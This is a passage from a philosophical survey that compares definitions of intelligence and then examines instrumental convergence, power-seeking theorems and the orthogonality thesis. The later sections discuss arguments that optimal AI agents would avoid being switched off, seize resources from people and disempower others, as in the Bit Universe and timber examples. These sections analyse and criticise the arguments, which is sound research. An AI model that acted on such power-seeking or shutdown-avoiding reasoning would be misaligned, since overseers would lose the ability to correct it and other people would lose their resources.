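Their main example is an argument between people who have to act together. Suppose a brother and sister inherit a farmhouse, which he wants to sell and she wants to live in. After weeks of arguing, they decide to run it as a guesthouse. Their partnership is a new individual with a goal that neither of them had considered before the argument. They still disagree about money, which may later change or end the partnership. Weinbaum and Veitas think nobody can deduce such an outcome from the starting positions, because the people involved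 settle it only by interacting.

Open-ended intelligence is the process by which different elements gradually come to coordinate, wherever it occurs. Weinbaum and Veitas think that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They also attribute a limited intelligence to stars and rivers, so their concept poorly meets Carnap's requirement of similarity to ordinary usage.

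Weinbaum and Veitas think that values emerge from the process too, much as prices emerge in a market. When many buyers and sellers haggle over the same goods, news of each bargain spreads and prices converge, though nobody chose the final price. Weinbaum and Veitas think even the value of preserving one's own identity has to develop, so they disagree with the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that this is an organism's basic value.

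They sketch a measure that combines two quantities. Integration is how much the elements' states depend on one another, and operational complexity is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole system can show. They don't say how to combine the two, and their formula for operational complexity conflicts with their description of it. They write that it is highest when the elements act independently, but the formula adds up the average mutual information between parts of the system, which is zero when the parts are independent. If four people each toss a coin to choose between tea and coffee, the formula gives 0 bits, but it gives 2 bits if three of them always copy the fourth.

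A better formula would still not measure what the agents were coordinating to do, so a well-coordinated gang of burglars could score as high as a lifeboat crew.

### Adaptive intelligence

*A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), takes account of what people use their abilities for. Sternberg notes that almost all definitions of intelligence mention adapting to the environment, but argues that IQ tests measure something else. Average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, but over the same period people developed nuclear weapons, heated the climate and caused air pollution that he links to about 4.2 million deaths a year. He calls what the tests measure "general intelligence" and uses "adaptive intelligence" only for abilities that people use in ways that serve biological adaptation.

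Adaptation here includes changing oneself, changing one's environment, and finding a new one. Sternberg doesn't rank cockroaches among the most intelligent species, although they have survived for roughly 300 million years, because they can do little to shape their surroundings.

Under Sternberg's 2019 definition, behaviour is adaptively intelligent only if it helps a species or a gene pool survive. His earlier, milder account treated wisdom as one ingredient of "successful intelligence", along with creative, analytical and practical skills. On that account, someone who brilliantly designed and built a weapon that could end civilisation would lose marks only for wisdom, and might still get a high total. Under the 2019 definition, the other skills cannot make up for the destruction.

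Sternberg says that, for his purposes, it doesn't matter whether the species or one's own gene pool has to survive. Climate change may threaten both, but a warlord who kills his rivals and has fifty children spreads his genes without helping the species. Biology gives no obvious reason to choose the species over the gene pool, since most biologists think that natural selection favours traits that help individuals or their genes to reproduce, even when those traits harm the species.

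Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022), in *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, use the common good as the standard for judging intelligence. They propose asking people about problems such as climate change and pandemics, and having experts rate the answers. A good answer would be guided by ethical values and balance people's interests as wise people do, according to balance theory. They contrast this adaptive intelligence with practical intelligence, which is skill at getting whatever one wants. They say many successful people have practical intelligence without adaptive intelligence.

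Something can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. A town library serves the common good but has little effect on the survival of the species, while a cruel dictatorship might keep the species going for a thousand years. Sternberg and his co-authors connect the standards by saying that people have a responsibility to keep their species going so that others can have the opportunities they had.

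The 2022 proposal also changes how testers score people, by judging them against the common good, a fixed standard that everyone could fail to meet. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so some people always come out above average. Sternberg and colleagues point out that a firm that pollutes less than its competitors may still pollute a great deal.

One can accept all these concerns and still deny that they are about intelligence. *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems* argues that all forms of intelligence are adaptive and that Sternberg's approach adds values. *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* describes conventional intelligence as equally useful for good and bad ends, and its examples include Nelson Mandela and Adolf Hitler. Sternberg replies that conventional tests depend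 on values too, because somebody decided that completing a number series matters more than preventing a disaster. Every test does involve such a choice, but that doesn't make a test of good citizenship a test of intelligence.

He also makes an exception that fits awkwardly with the survival test. He says that people who burned coal because the best evidence of their day favoured it may have been adaptively intelligent, even though their behaviour did harm. Here he judges people by how they used the evidence available to them, a standard similar to that of more conventional definitions.

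### Adapting with too little, and learning efficiently

The AI researcher Pei Wang also defines intelligence as adaptation, but he doesn't require it to serve the species. Chen reports that Wang means a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition, but for Wang, intelligence is the ability to cope with them. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, Wang's was the most popular of nine definitions, with 56 per cent agreeing or strongly agreeing.

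For Wang, adaptation depends more on effort than on results. A doctor in a remote clinic with three drugs and no laboratory shows intelligence by making the best use of what she has, even if her patient dies. So does a poisoner who improvises with what is in the kitchen, because nothing in the definition makes one goal better than another.

Chen objects that adaptation is too broad a standard. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and small jumping spiders vary their hunting movements to suit their prey, but people usually don't consider either very intelligent. He also thinks the standard undervalues planning, because it judges an agent by how it responds to an existing environment. Wang can partly answer this second objection, since he counts changing the environment to suit the agent's desires as adaptation.

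François Chollet, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If one beginner reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games and another needs 2,000, the first is more intelligent in this respect, provided that they started with the same knowledge. Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, whereas Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes it as concerning skill and generalisation when prior knowledge and experience are limited. The second reading fits the word "efficiency" better, since there is no need to economise on something unlimited.

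Chen raises two further objections. Studies suggest that children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline as people grow up. Also, if one student learns the first 90 per cent of a subject faster and another learns the rest faster, their ranking depends on where the tester stops.

The tester also chooses the skills. Chollet wants to compare machines with specifically human-like intelligence, which limits the choice to the kinds of skills people can learn, but these include picking pockets as well as surgery. Each new skill widens what an agent could do, but the definition measures how efficiently the agent learns rather than how many options it has, so an agent that slowly acquired a thousand skills could score lower than one that quickly acquired ten.

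### Mixed definitions from 2026

Some recent proposals combine achieving goals with having or keeping options. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and the ability to benefit from the predictions. He includes the second ability, which he calls "gainability", because most people wouldn't call a weather forecasting system intelligent, even though it predicts well. He divides gainability into proposing possible actions and judging how good a state of affairs is.

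Chen argues that an agent with more actions to choose from is more likely to find a good one. For example, a student who proposes ten solutions to a mathematical problem will probably find a more elegant one than a student who proposes one or two. Chen suggests measuring creativity by how much the proposed actions vary, which would discount unhelpful near copies, such as ten versions of the same mistake.

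On this account, noticing options counts toward intelligence, but creating them doesn't. A prisoner who thinks of five ways out of her cell has more gainability than one who thinks of none, even if both have the same door, window and guard. A visitor who unlocks the door gives both prisoners a new option without making either more intelligent.

On this definition, the agent's own values determine what counts as a benefit. A father who works himself to exhaustion to give his children a better life can be acting intelligently, because he values their lives more than his comfort. A fanatic who ruins himself for a terrible cause can also be acting intelligently.

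Djordjevic wants to distinguish intelligence from mere order, which crystals and hurricanes also have. He defines intelligence as a limited system's capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness in a range of environments. The structure must be useful, meaning it carries information about whatever matters for staying viable or achieving a goal.

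In Djordjevic's small example, an agent sees two binary signals. The first indicates which of two actions will keep the agent viable, and the second is irrelevant. One agent stores only the first signal, another stores both, and a third stores only the second. They have 1, 1 and 0 bits of useful information, respectively. The first two agents always choose correctly in training, and the third is right half the time. Djordjevic then tests them in 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant signals and measures their "adaptive reach", the share of environments in which they stay viable. The first agent, which learned the rule, scores 1.00, the second, which memorised everything, scores 0.54, and the third scores 0.

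Djordjevic acknowledges that physics cannot supply the standard of viability or success, so somebody has to choose it. The standard might be survival for an animal, or a goal or safety rule that designers set for a machine. In the example, that choice decides which agents are intelligent. If somebody decides that only the second signal matters, the third agent now has 1 bit of useful information and the first has none, though neither agent has changed.

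He says that useful structure helps an agent preserve "viable futures", among other things. But adaptive reach is the probability that the agent stays viable or achieves its goal, averaged over environments. A walker who knows one safe route home scores the same as one who knows fifty, as long as both get home. Knowing extra routes raises the score only if something might block the first.

Another proposal, which gives options a more direct role, defines intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information. An intelligent system uses feedback to direct energy and other resources towards its goals, while maintaining itself or those goals and keeping or widening its future options. On this definition, intelligence depends on the quality of control rather than the amount of energy, so a sailor who reads the wind and trims her sail is intelligent and a storm isn't, even though she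 directs only a tiny fraction of the storm's energy.

This definition doesn't specify how much progress towards a goal an agent should give up for more options. It therefore doesn't settle whether it would be intelligent for the paperclip maker to finish by turning its own factories into paperclips.

### The accounts compared

| Account | Who supplies the goals | Do bad goals lower the score? | Does widening options raise it? |
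| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | The environment, through rewards | No | Only if it brings more reward |
| Waser, on wisdom | Everyone who has goals | Yes, if they block other goals | Yes, at least if someone uses the options |
| Weinbaum and Veitas | Nobody at first; goals form through interaction | No | Only as part of coordinated behaviour |
| Sternberg | The definition: survival of the species or gene pool | Yes, if they threaten survival | Only if it helps survival |
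| Sternberg and colleagues | The definition: the common good, as experts judge it | Yes | Only if it serves the common good |
| Wang | The agent's own desires | No | Not in itself |
| Chollet | The tester, who chooses the tasks | No | No, only the efficiency of learning counts |
| Chen | The agent, through what it values | No | Yes, if the agent thinks of them |
| Djordjevic | Whoever sets the standard of success | Only if the standard rules them out | Only if it makes success more likely |
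| Adaptive control of energy | The agent | Only if they use up its options | Yes |

Only Waser's account both penalises goals that harm others and directly rewards widening options, and he calls the result wisdom rather than intelligence. Chen's definition and the energy definition reward an agent for having more options even if it wants them for a terrible purpose. Sternberg's versions penalise such a purpose, but they treat options as useful only for survival or the common good.

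### Whether an agent that forms its own goals can fail

An agent that forms its own goals might avoid failure by giving up every goal it doesn't achieve, like an archer who paints the target around the arrow after each shot. If so, no agent could count as unintelligent on an account without given goals.

Suppose a medical student fails her exams and becomes a gardener. She has a new goal, but she still failed at the one she had when she took the exams. If we judge each attempt by the goal the agent had at the time, an agent can fail even at a goal that nobody gave it. Weinbaum and Veitas can accept this, because they present open-ended intelligence as a complement to the usual concept of intelligence. They think the usual concept explains an agent's behaviour well once its values have become stable.

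It is harder to say whether she was right to change her goal. Weinbaum and Veitas can ask only whether the change produced a more coordinated whole, and they don't always count a breakdown as a failure. When scientists replace a theory with a better one, for example, the old structure falls apart as part of the scientists' development. So the worry is justified for the process of forming goals, because on this account almost any outcome could be a stage in something larger.

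Chen relies on the agent's own judgement, arguing that an agent that cannot evaluate its state cannot tell whether it is doing better than before. But being able to evaluate is not enough. If the student would rate her life as perfect whether she was a surgeon, a gardener or a prisoner, she could never do badly by her own standards. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by keeping the rewards out of the agent's control.

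Sternberg and Djordjevic can also identify when an agent has failed, because their standards don't depend on what it comes to want. The drawback is that the agent's own judgment about its goals is no longer final. Under Sternberg's 2019 definition, if an agent decides after long reflection that survival matters less than something else, that decision counts against it whatever its reasons.

One could instead judge a change of goals by the options it leaves open. If the student takes up gardening, she can still retake her exams, start a business or move abroad. If she takes up heroin, she may achieve her new goal every day while losing the chance to do almost anything else. We can call the second change a failure without deciding whether she ought to have been a doctor. But this standard also counts against a nun's lifelong vows, even if she never regrets them.

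## Resource-building: a means to goals or part of intelligence itself

The medical student who takes up gardening can still retake her exams partly because she has her health, some savings and a quiet room. These resources keep her options open whatever goals she chooses. On the goal-achievement account, they are means, and her intelligence shows in what she achieves with them. On the opportunity account, building them up is itself an exercise of intelligence, even before she uses them.

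### Why almost any agent would want resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable machines would have incentives to gather resources, whatever goals their designers gave them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) restate his reasoning using the paperclip maker. The machine could make more paperclips with more matter, energy and computing power, so it prefers plans that begin by acquiring these things, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

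Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that machines would have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. In the case of resources, his argument goes roughly as follows:

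1. The agent has a final goal and is good at finding means to it.
2. With mature technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any final goal.
3. Having more of them would therefore improve the agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal.
4. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice this.
5. Acquiring them will cost the agent less than they are worth to it.
6. So agents with a wide range of final goals will try to acquire them.

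Bostrom's short statement of the thesis leaves out the step about how much it takes to acquire resources, but he argues for it separately. Once a machine can build a self-copying spacecraft, it can colonise much of the observable universe using only the resources needed for the first successful launch, provided that nobody else lives there. Even resources of little value are then worth acquiring. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan how best to use the planet, or to build defences for it. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

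He also says the argument is weaker for an agent that lacks the technology to collect resources easily or turn them into something useful, because the resources may not be worth the effort. It is also weaker for an agent with equally powerful rivals, because they may already have taken everything.

The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by hoarding resources first.

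One could reply that a superintelligence would acquire resources at much lower cost than people do. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. For example, a machine that wanted the night sky to stay exactly as it is would find Bostrom's spacecraft extremely costly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent can pursue a useful thing to very different degrees. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who argues that a machine would disempower humanity to gain resources has to show that its competing concerns are weak or absent. Bostrom's examples, such as a machine whose only goal is to calculate the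 digits of pi, are defined to have no such concerns. Both sides accept that resources are useful, so this part of the dispute is about which goals machines will have.

Bostrom's phrase about improving an agent's chances also needs interpretation. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's depend on what counts as promoting a goal. If any increase in probability is enough, buying one lottery ticket promotes the goal of becoming rich. That makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful for predicting what anyone will do.

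### When an agent takes, trades or leaves things alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require the agent to allocate particular resources to the region, and an action can use up resources, produce new ones, or both. Resources include technology, such as a furnace that turns ore into steel. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores.

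The model rests on strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best strategy. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, and more resources can never make the agent worse off. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, and Gallow's milk-delivering machine doesn't fit the model. Other people appear only as part of a region, and the agent can predict how they will respond.

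Suppose that people live in a valley and nothing that happens there affects an agent's score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether the agent will still act there to get resources. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that may need some resources but doesn't permanently use any up, and that produces something new. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy spent on them. (The formal definition is stricter and requires every step to return what it used.) A "free lunch" needs no resources even to begin.

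They prove three theorems about such a valley:

- If a cheap lunch there would not interfere with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy includes gathering resources in the valley.
- If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every best strategy includes gathering resources in the valley.
- The same is true of an agent that cares about the valley a little. If the valley's condition can change its score by at most 5 points, and the resources would add more than 5 points elsewhere, the agent will gather them.

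These theorems don't show that the agent harms anyone. As they define it, an agent gathers resources whenever it does something in the valley that gives it new ones, such as buying timber from the villagers or putting solar panels on a bare hillside.

The harm appears in a toy example called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a digit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region contains four 0s and the valley also has four digits. If the agent leaves the valley alone, it can burn two of its own digits and flip the other two to 1s. If it burns the valley instead, it can flip all four of its own digits to 1s.

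The valley isn't safe even if the agent cares about it, because the agent wants 1s there too. It will burn some digits and turn almost all the rest into 1s. Residents who liked an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it either way.

The agent trades if it gains more by trading than by the alternatives. Suppose the villagers own 100 units of timber and the agent could gain 30 by trading with them. If fighting for all the timber would use up the equivalent of 80 units, the agent would gain only 20, so it trades. If it becomes strong enough to seize the timber while using up only 10, it gains 90 and stops trading. It leaves the valley alone only if it values the valley's present state more than what it would gain, or if every way of getting the timber would use up more than the timber is worth.

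Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a machine that mined asteroids would still gain by also collecting the Earth's energy, unless collecting it took more resources than it yielded. This is their answer to people who expect powerful machines to ignore humanity because space has so much more to offer. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that plants and other living matter hold about ten times as much on an average square metre.

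They say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. The theorems are useful mainly for showing what a critic has to deny. Someone who expects a powerful machine to leave people alone has to say whether it will value their surroundings, whether exploiting those surroundings would use more resources than it gained, or whether the machine is not a maximiser of this kind.

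### What a count of possible goals can prove

Turner and colleagues get a similar result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* without dividing the world into regions or mentioning resources. Their agents move among a finite number of states, receive a reward in each, and behave optimally. Turner and colleagues ask which choices would be best under most reward functions.

The traveller at the fork, who can take the path to a or go to the workshop for b, c, d or e, shows what "most" means here. Any five different values can be assigned to the five outcomes, one to each, in 120 ways. In 24 of them a has the highest value, so she should take the path, and in the other 96 she should go to the workshop.

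The general theorem applies when the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other, once we relabel some states. The choice with more futures is then best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other, and it leads to at least as much POWER, the average value attainable over many possible goals. Similar reasoning applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run and can be switched off. If being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, avoiding that state is best under most arrangements, as long as the agent can settle in several others. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

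These theorems hold for any probability distribution over goals, but the word "most" assumes that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If nearly every traveller on the road has come for a, the 96 arrangements that favour the workshop are little help in predicting where the travellers will go.

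Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. They also show that an agent can seek POWER in a way that isn't optimal for most goals, because POWER averages attainable value across goals. Suppose a detour would raise the attainable value for two goals out of ten by 0.5 and reduce it for the other eight by 0.05. The average rises by 0.06, so the detour increases POWER, but an agent with any of those eight goals should avoid it.

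Thorstad uses an example called "Dreamland" to object to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with an enormous network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best under most arrangements of the rewards. By this reasoning, designers could make a dangerous machine harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

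That may seem absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the kind of counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid being switched off. The four chairs that differ by a grain of dust raise the same difficulty. A good reply is that staying switched on, unlike counting sheep, really does allow many different outcomes, but this relies on a judgement about which differences matter to the agents we are likely to build, which the theorem does not supply.

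### Agents with random goals

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He asks whether, when Sia must choose one of n actions, any of them has a better than 1/n chance of being chosen.

He proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. This alone doesn't refute the thesis, which is about what is likely. Turning to probabilities, he finds three biases. Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards resources, survival or better technology.

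Having more resources often means having more choices later, but the two aren't the same. A man who spends his youth in a remote mine may come home with a chest of gold but be too old for most of what he could once have done.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. He assumes very little about the agent's goals: that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

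Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. If the extra lotteries widen the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power might have this effect, since it could improve the agent's chances of achieving whatever it decides to pursue. He admits that this idealises resources quite a bit.

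Most real choices close off some options. Tarsney proves that, without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can rank all such choices by power in a way that predicts what the agent will do. A simplified version of his proof has three outcomes, such as three dishes that a restaurant serves at random. In one restaurant, a diner can rule out any one dish, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In another, she can pick one dish to have a probability of 3/5, and the others have 1/5 each.

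| Diner | Can rule out one dish | Can favour one dish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes two dishes (value 1), hates the third (value 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes one dish (value 1), hates the other two (value 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The diner who is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst, while the one who is hard to please wants the power to get the best. No single ranking of the two restaurants by power predicts both diners' choices.

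The exception is an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find this attractive, unless it expected to do very well anyway or would have to sacrifice a great deal to try. The convergence thesis is therefore a better guide to a machine with a real chance of such power than to one with many rivals, for which pursuing power is risky and may rule out other things it wants, such as a quiet life.

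Gallow and Tarsney agree more than their titles suggest. Gallow accepts that power would be useful if agents gave up nothing to get it, but notes that the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies, in effect, that it is still informative to know that agents will take risks for power. Neither shows that agents with random goals usually make the sacrifices needed to gain resources in practice. Whether they do depends on the choices that machines actually face.

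### Whether universal intelligence values options for themselves

In all these arguments, resources are a means to goals. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, come closer to the opportunity account. They study Self-AIXI, an agent related to AIXI that predicts its own actions, and interpret one term in its formula as a form of empowerment, roughly the agent's observable control over its future. They argue that such an agent seeks power both to secure future reward and as "a direct consequence of empowerment maximization."

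This is not true of universal intelligence in general, because AIXI, the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, maximises only expected reward and does not value options for their own sake. An environment could give the full reward only to an agent locked in a cell, where nothing it does has any effect. Once AIXI was confident that it was in this environment, it would enter the cell and its empowerment would fall to 0.

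Hayashi and Takahashi also prove that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. So even if the term rewards keeping options open, it cannot make the agent keep giving up much reward for them in the long run. A reward-seeking agent will also often behave as if it valued options, like the agent that earned money before it knew whether its environment would reward jelly or soup. Such behavior supports the goal-achievement account at least as well as the opportunity account.

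### An agent that never spends

Defenders of the opportunity account can still say that building resources is part of intelligence, regardless of what AIXI maximises. The first farmer who kept the best seed for planting did something intelligent as soon as the method worked, before anyone ate the larger harvest.

An example shows what happens if we count only opportunities. An agent starts with one unit of a resource, and whatever it holds doubles every round. It can spend units at any time, and each unit it spends achieves one goal.

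Suppose the agent wants to achieve as many goals as possible in ten rounds. It should wait until the end, when it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units, and spend them all. If it spent one unit after every doubling, and the last remaining unit at the end, it would achieve only 11 goals. Spending just one unit after the first doubling would leave it with 512 fewer units at the end.

Now suppose that another agent's score is the number of units it holds. Spending lowers this score, so the agent never spends. After ten rounds of doubling, it has 1,024 units and has achieved no goals. An observer could not have told the two agents apart until the last round. Yet on a pure opportunity account, the agent that never spends has the perfect strategy, while the one that achieves 1,024 goals reduces its score to zero in the last round.

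The goal-seeker avoids this trap only because it has a deadline. Without one, it could always double its achievements by waiting another round, so it would never spend either. Discounting the future doesn't necessarily help, because if a goal achieved one round later is worth 0.9 as much, waiting still multiplies the total value by 1.8. In practice, growth slows or something threatens the stock, and the goal-seeker then has a reason to start spending. The hoarder has no such reason unless spending would increase its future stock.

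The obvious repair is to count opportunities because agents use some of them, so that a unit is worth the goals it is likely to help achieve. The hoarder's 1,024 units are then worth nothing if it will certainly never spend any, and 256 goals if there is a one-in-four chance that it will spend them all.

Agents need to use some of their opportunities, but not all of them. A fire extinguisher that hangs unused on a kitchen wall for twenty years was still worth buying, because some kitchens do catch fire. Bostrom makes a related point that, in the standard models, information has no value to an agent who knows it will never affect any of their decisions, though these models assume that nobody wants knowledge for its own sake.

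This repair brings the opportunity account much closer to the goal-achievement account. Opportunities are now valuable because they lead to achieved goals, which is already why resources are valuable under the goal-achievement account. The two accounts still differ on whose goals count and when those goals arise. Suppose the agent leaves its 1,024 units in a shed and dies, and villagers it never met use 600 of them for projects it never imagined. The agent has achieved none of its own goals, but under the repaired opportunity account we can credit it with 600.

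A defender who wants to concede less could give unused opportunities some value of their own. Suppose a stored unit counts half as much as an achieved goal. The agent then builds for ten rounds and spends everything, because this gives it 1,024 points instead of 512. But if a stored unit counts for more than an achieved goal, the agent goes back to hoarding. The weight therefore has to be less than one, and the idea of an opportunity doesn't determine how much less.

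### Making and taking

In the doubling example, the new units come from nowhere, so the agent gets richer without making anyone else poorer. But people also get richer by taking what others have, and a measure of one agent's own options cannot distinguish these two ways of getting richer.

Suppose that a woman lives in an empty field where only outcome a is possible, while her neighbour has a workshop like the traveller's. She can build a similar workshop of her own or throw the neighbour out and use his, leaving him with the field. If the values of the outcomes are independent, as before, their POWER is as follows:

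| What she does | Her POWER | Her neighbour's POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Builds a workshop | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Takes his workshop | 4/5 | 1/2 |

She gains 0.3 either way. If we measure her intelligence by how much she raises her own POWER, building and stealing are equally intelligent, and the same is true if we use empowerment. If stealing takes an afternoon and building takes a month, stealing will score higher on a measure that also counts her options along the way. The neighbour might retaliate or refuse to trade with her, which would reduce her future options, but then stealing would score lower than building only because it harmed her.

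Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition doesn't distinguish making resources from taking them either. They say an agent is "seizing resources" when its actions increase its own pool of resources, which covers building a solar panel as well as stripping a village. The Bit Universe then makes the outlook seem worse than the theorems alone would, because agents in it can't create resources. Burning one digit yields exactly enough energy to change another, so the total of digits and energy never increases, and an agent that wants more than its own region can supply has to use up somebody else's resources.

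Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney gives a case in which it doesn't. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and none has less because the others have it too. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

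Making more of something can ease such conflicts when people want things like bread or tools, but not when two people each want the final say over the same decision. Making something also usually involves taking something. A fisherman may weave his own net from his own flax, but the fish he catches are no longer there for anyone else. Bostrom's spacecraft might turn the matter of uninhabited galaxies into useful machinery without taking anything from anyone alive, but a civilisation that arose there later would find that matter already used.

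## Whether more intelligence brings benevolence

The woman in the empty field has a good reason to build her own workshop instead of taking her neighbour's, but only if she cares what happens to him. Counting her own options, by any measure, doesn't make her care. People often assume that greater intelligence would. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they perform better. The economist Scott Sumner has openly defended a similar idea. According to the post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, he sees a pattern in which agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and sounds cautiously optimistic that it will continue when machines are smarter than people.

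### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be very unintelligent or more intelligent than any human.

He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

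Bostrom thinks people misunderstand artificial minds because they judge them by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very similar minds compared with the full range of minds that could exist, though they seem very different to us. He borrows another illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed monsters from other planets carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumed that even a giant insect would find women attractive. An alien that had evolved might well care about food, injury and its young, but a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that calculates digits of pi forever than one with human values.

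The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if every superintelligence ever built were kind. It doesn't imply that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. Bostrom thinks people might be able to predict a superintelligence's goals if they knew what its designers wanted and trusted their skill, or if engineers had copied it from a human brain.

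### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* begins with famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with bombs. These examples show that brilliance doesn't guarantee kindness in humans, but a few famous names can't rule out that clever people are slightly kinder on average.

Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. These conditions exclude an agent that wants to be much less efficient, and one whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

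Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. Someone can attach a reward to any measurable goal, and AIXI will pursue whatever earns the reward. Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking a similar, equally impossible agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. That machine is the intelligent agent he is looking for.

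One could object that the best possible machine with a certain goal might still be rather poor at achieving it. Armstrong replies by listing what someone who says this has to believe. There must be some goal G that no efficient machine in our world could have. Neither training nor evolution could then produce such a machine, and nor could a society with huge resources and a million years to work on it, even under threat of destruction. Since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent, a rich society that was highly motivated to achieve G for itself could not achieve it either.

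He thinks the claim about a society pursuing G contradicts everything we know about human nature. Suppose G is covering the Moon with paperclips. A rich society that wanted this badly enough could surely make a start, using much the same engineering as for a useful project on the Moon. It is hard to see why the pointlessness of the goal would make that engineering fail.

Armstrong says only that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for machines that people might build. Some designs keep the goal in a separate component, so engineers could replace it without changing the planning. Neural networks and human brains don't have such a component. But he thinks that if engineers can build human-level AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had. Those humans include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists.

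The argument works best for goals that are easy to measure. A counter can reward a machine for each paperclip, but nobody knows how to build one that rewards it for each life that goes well. So even though this method makes strange goals possible, it doesn't make benevolent goals easy to set.

### How much depends on the definition

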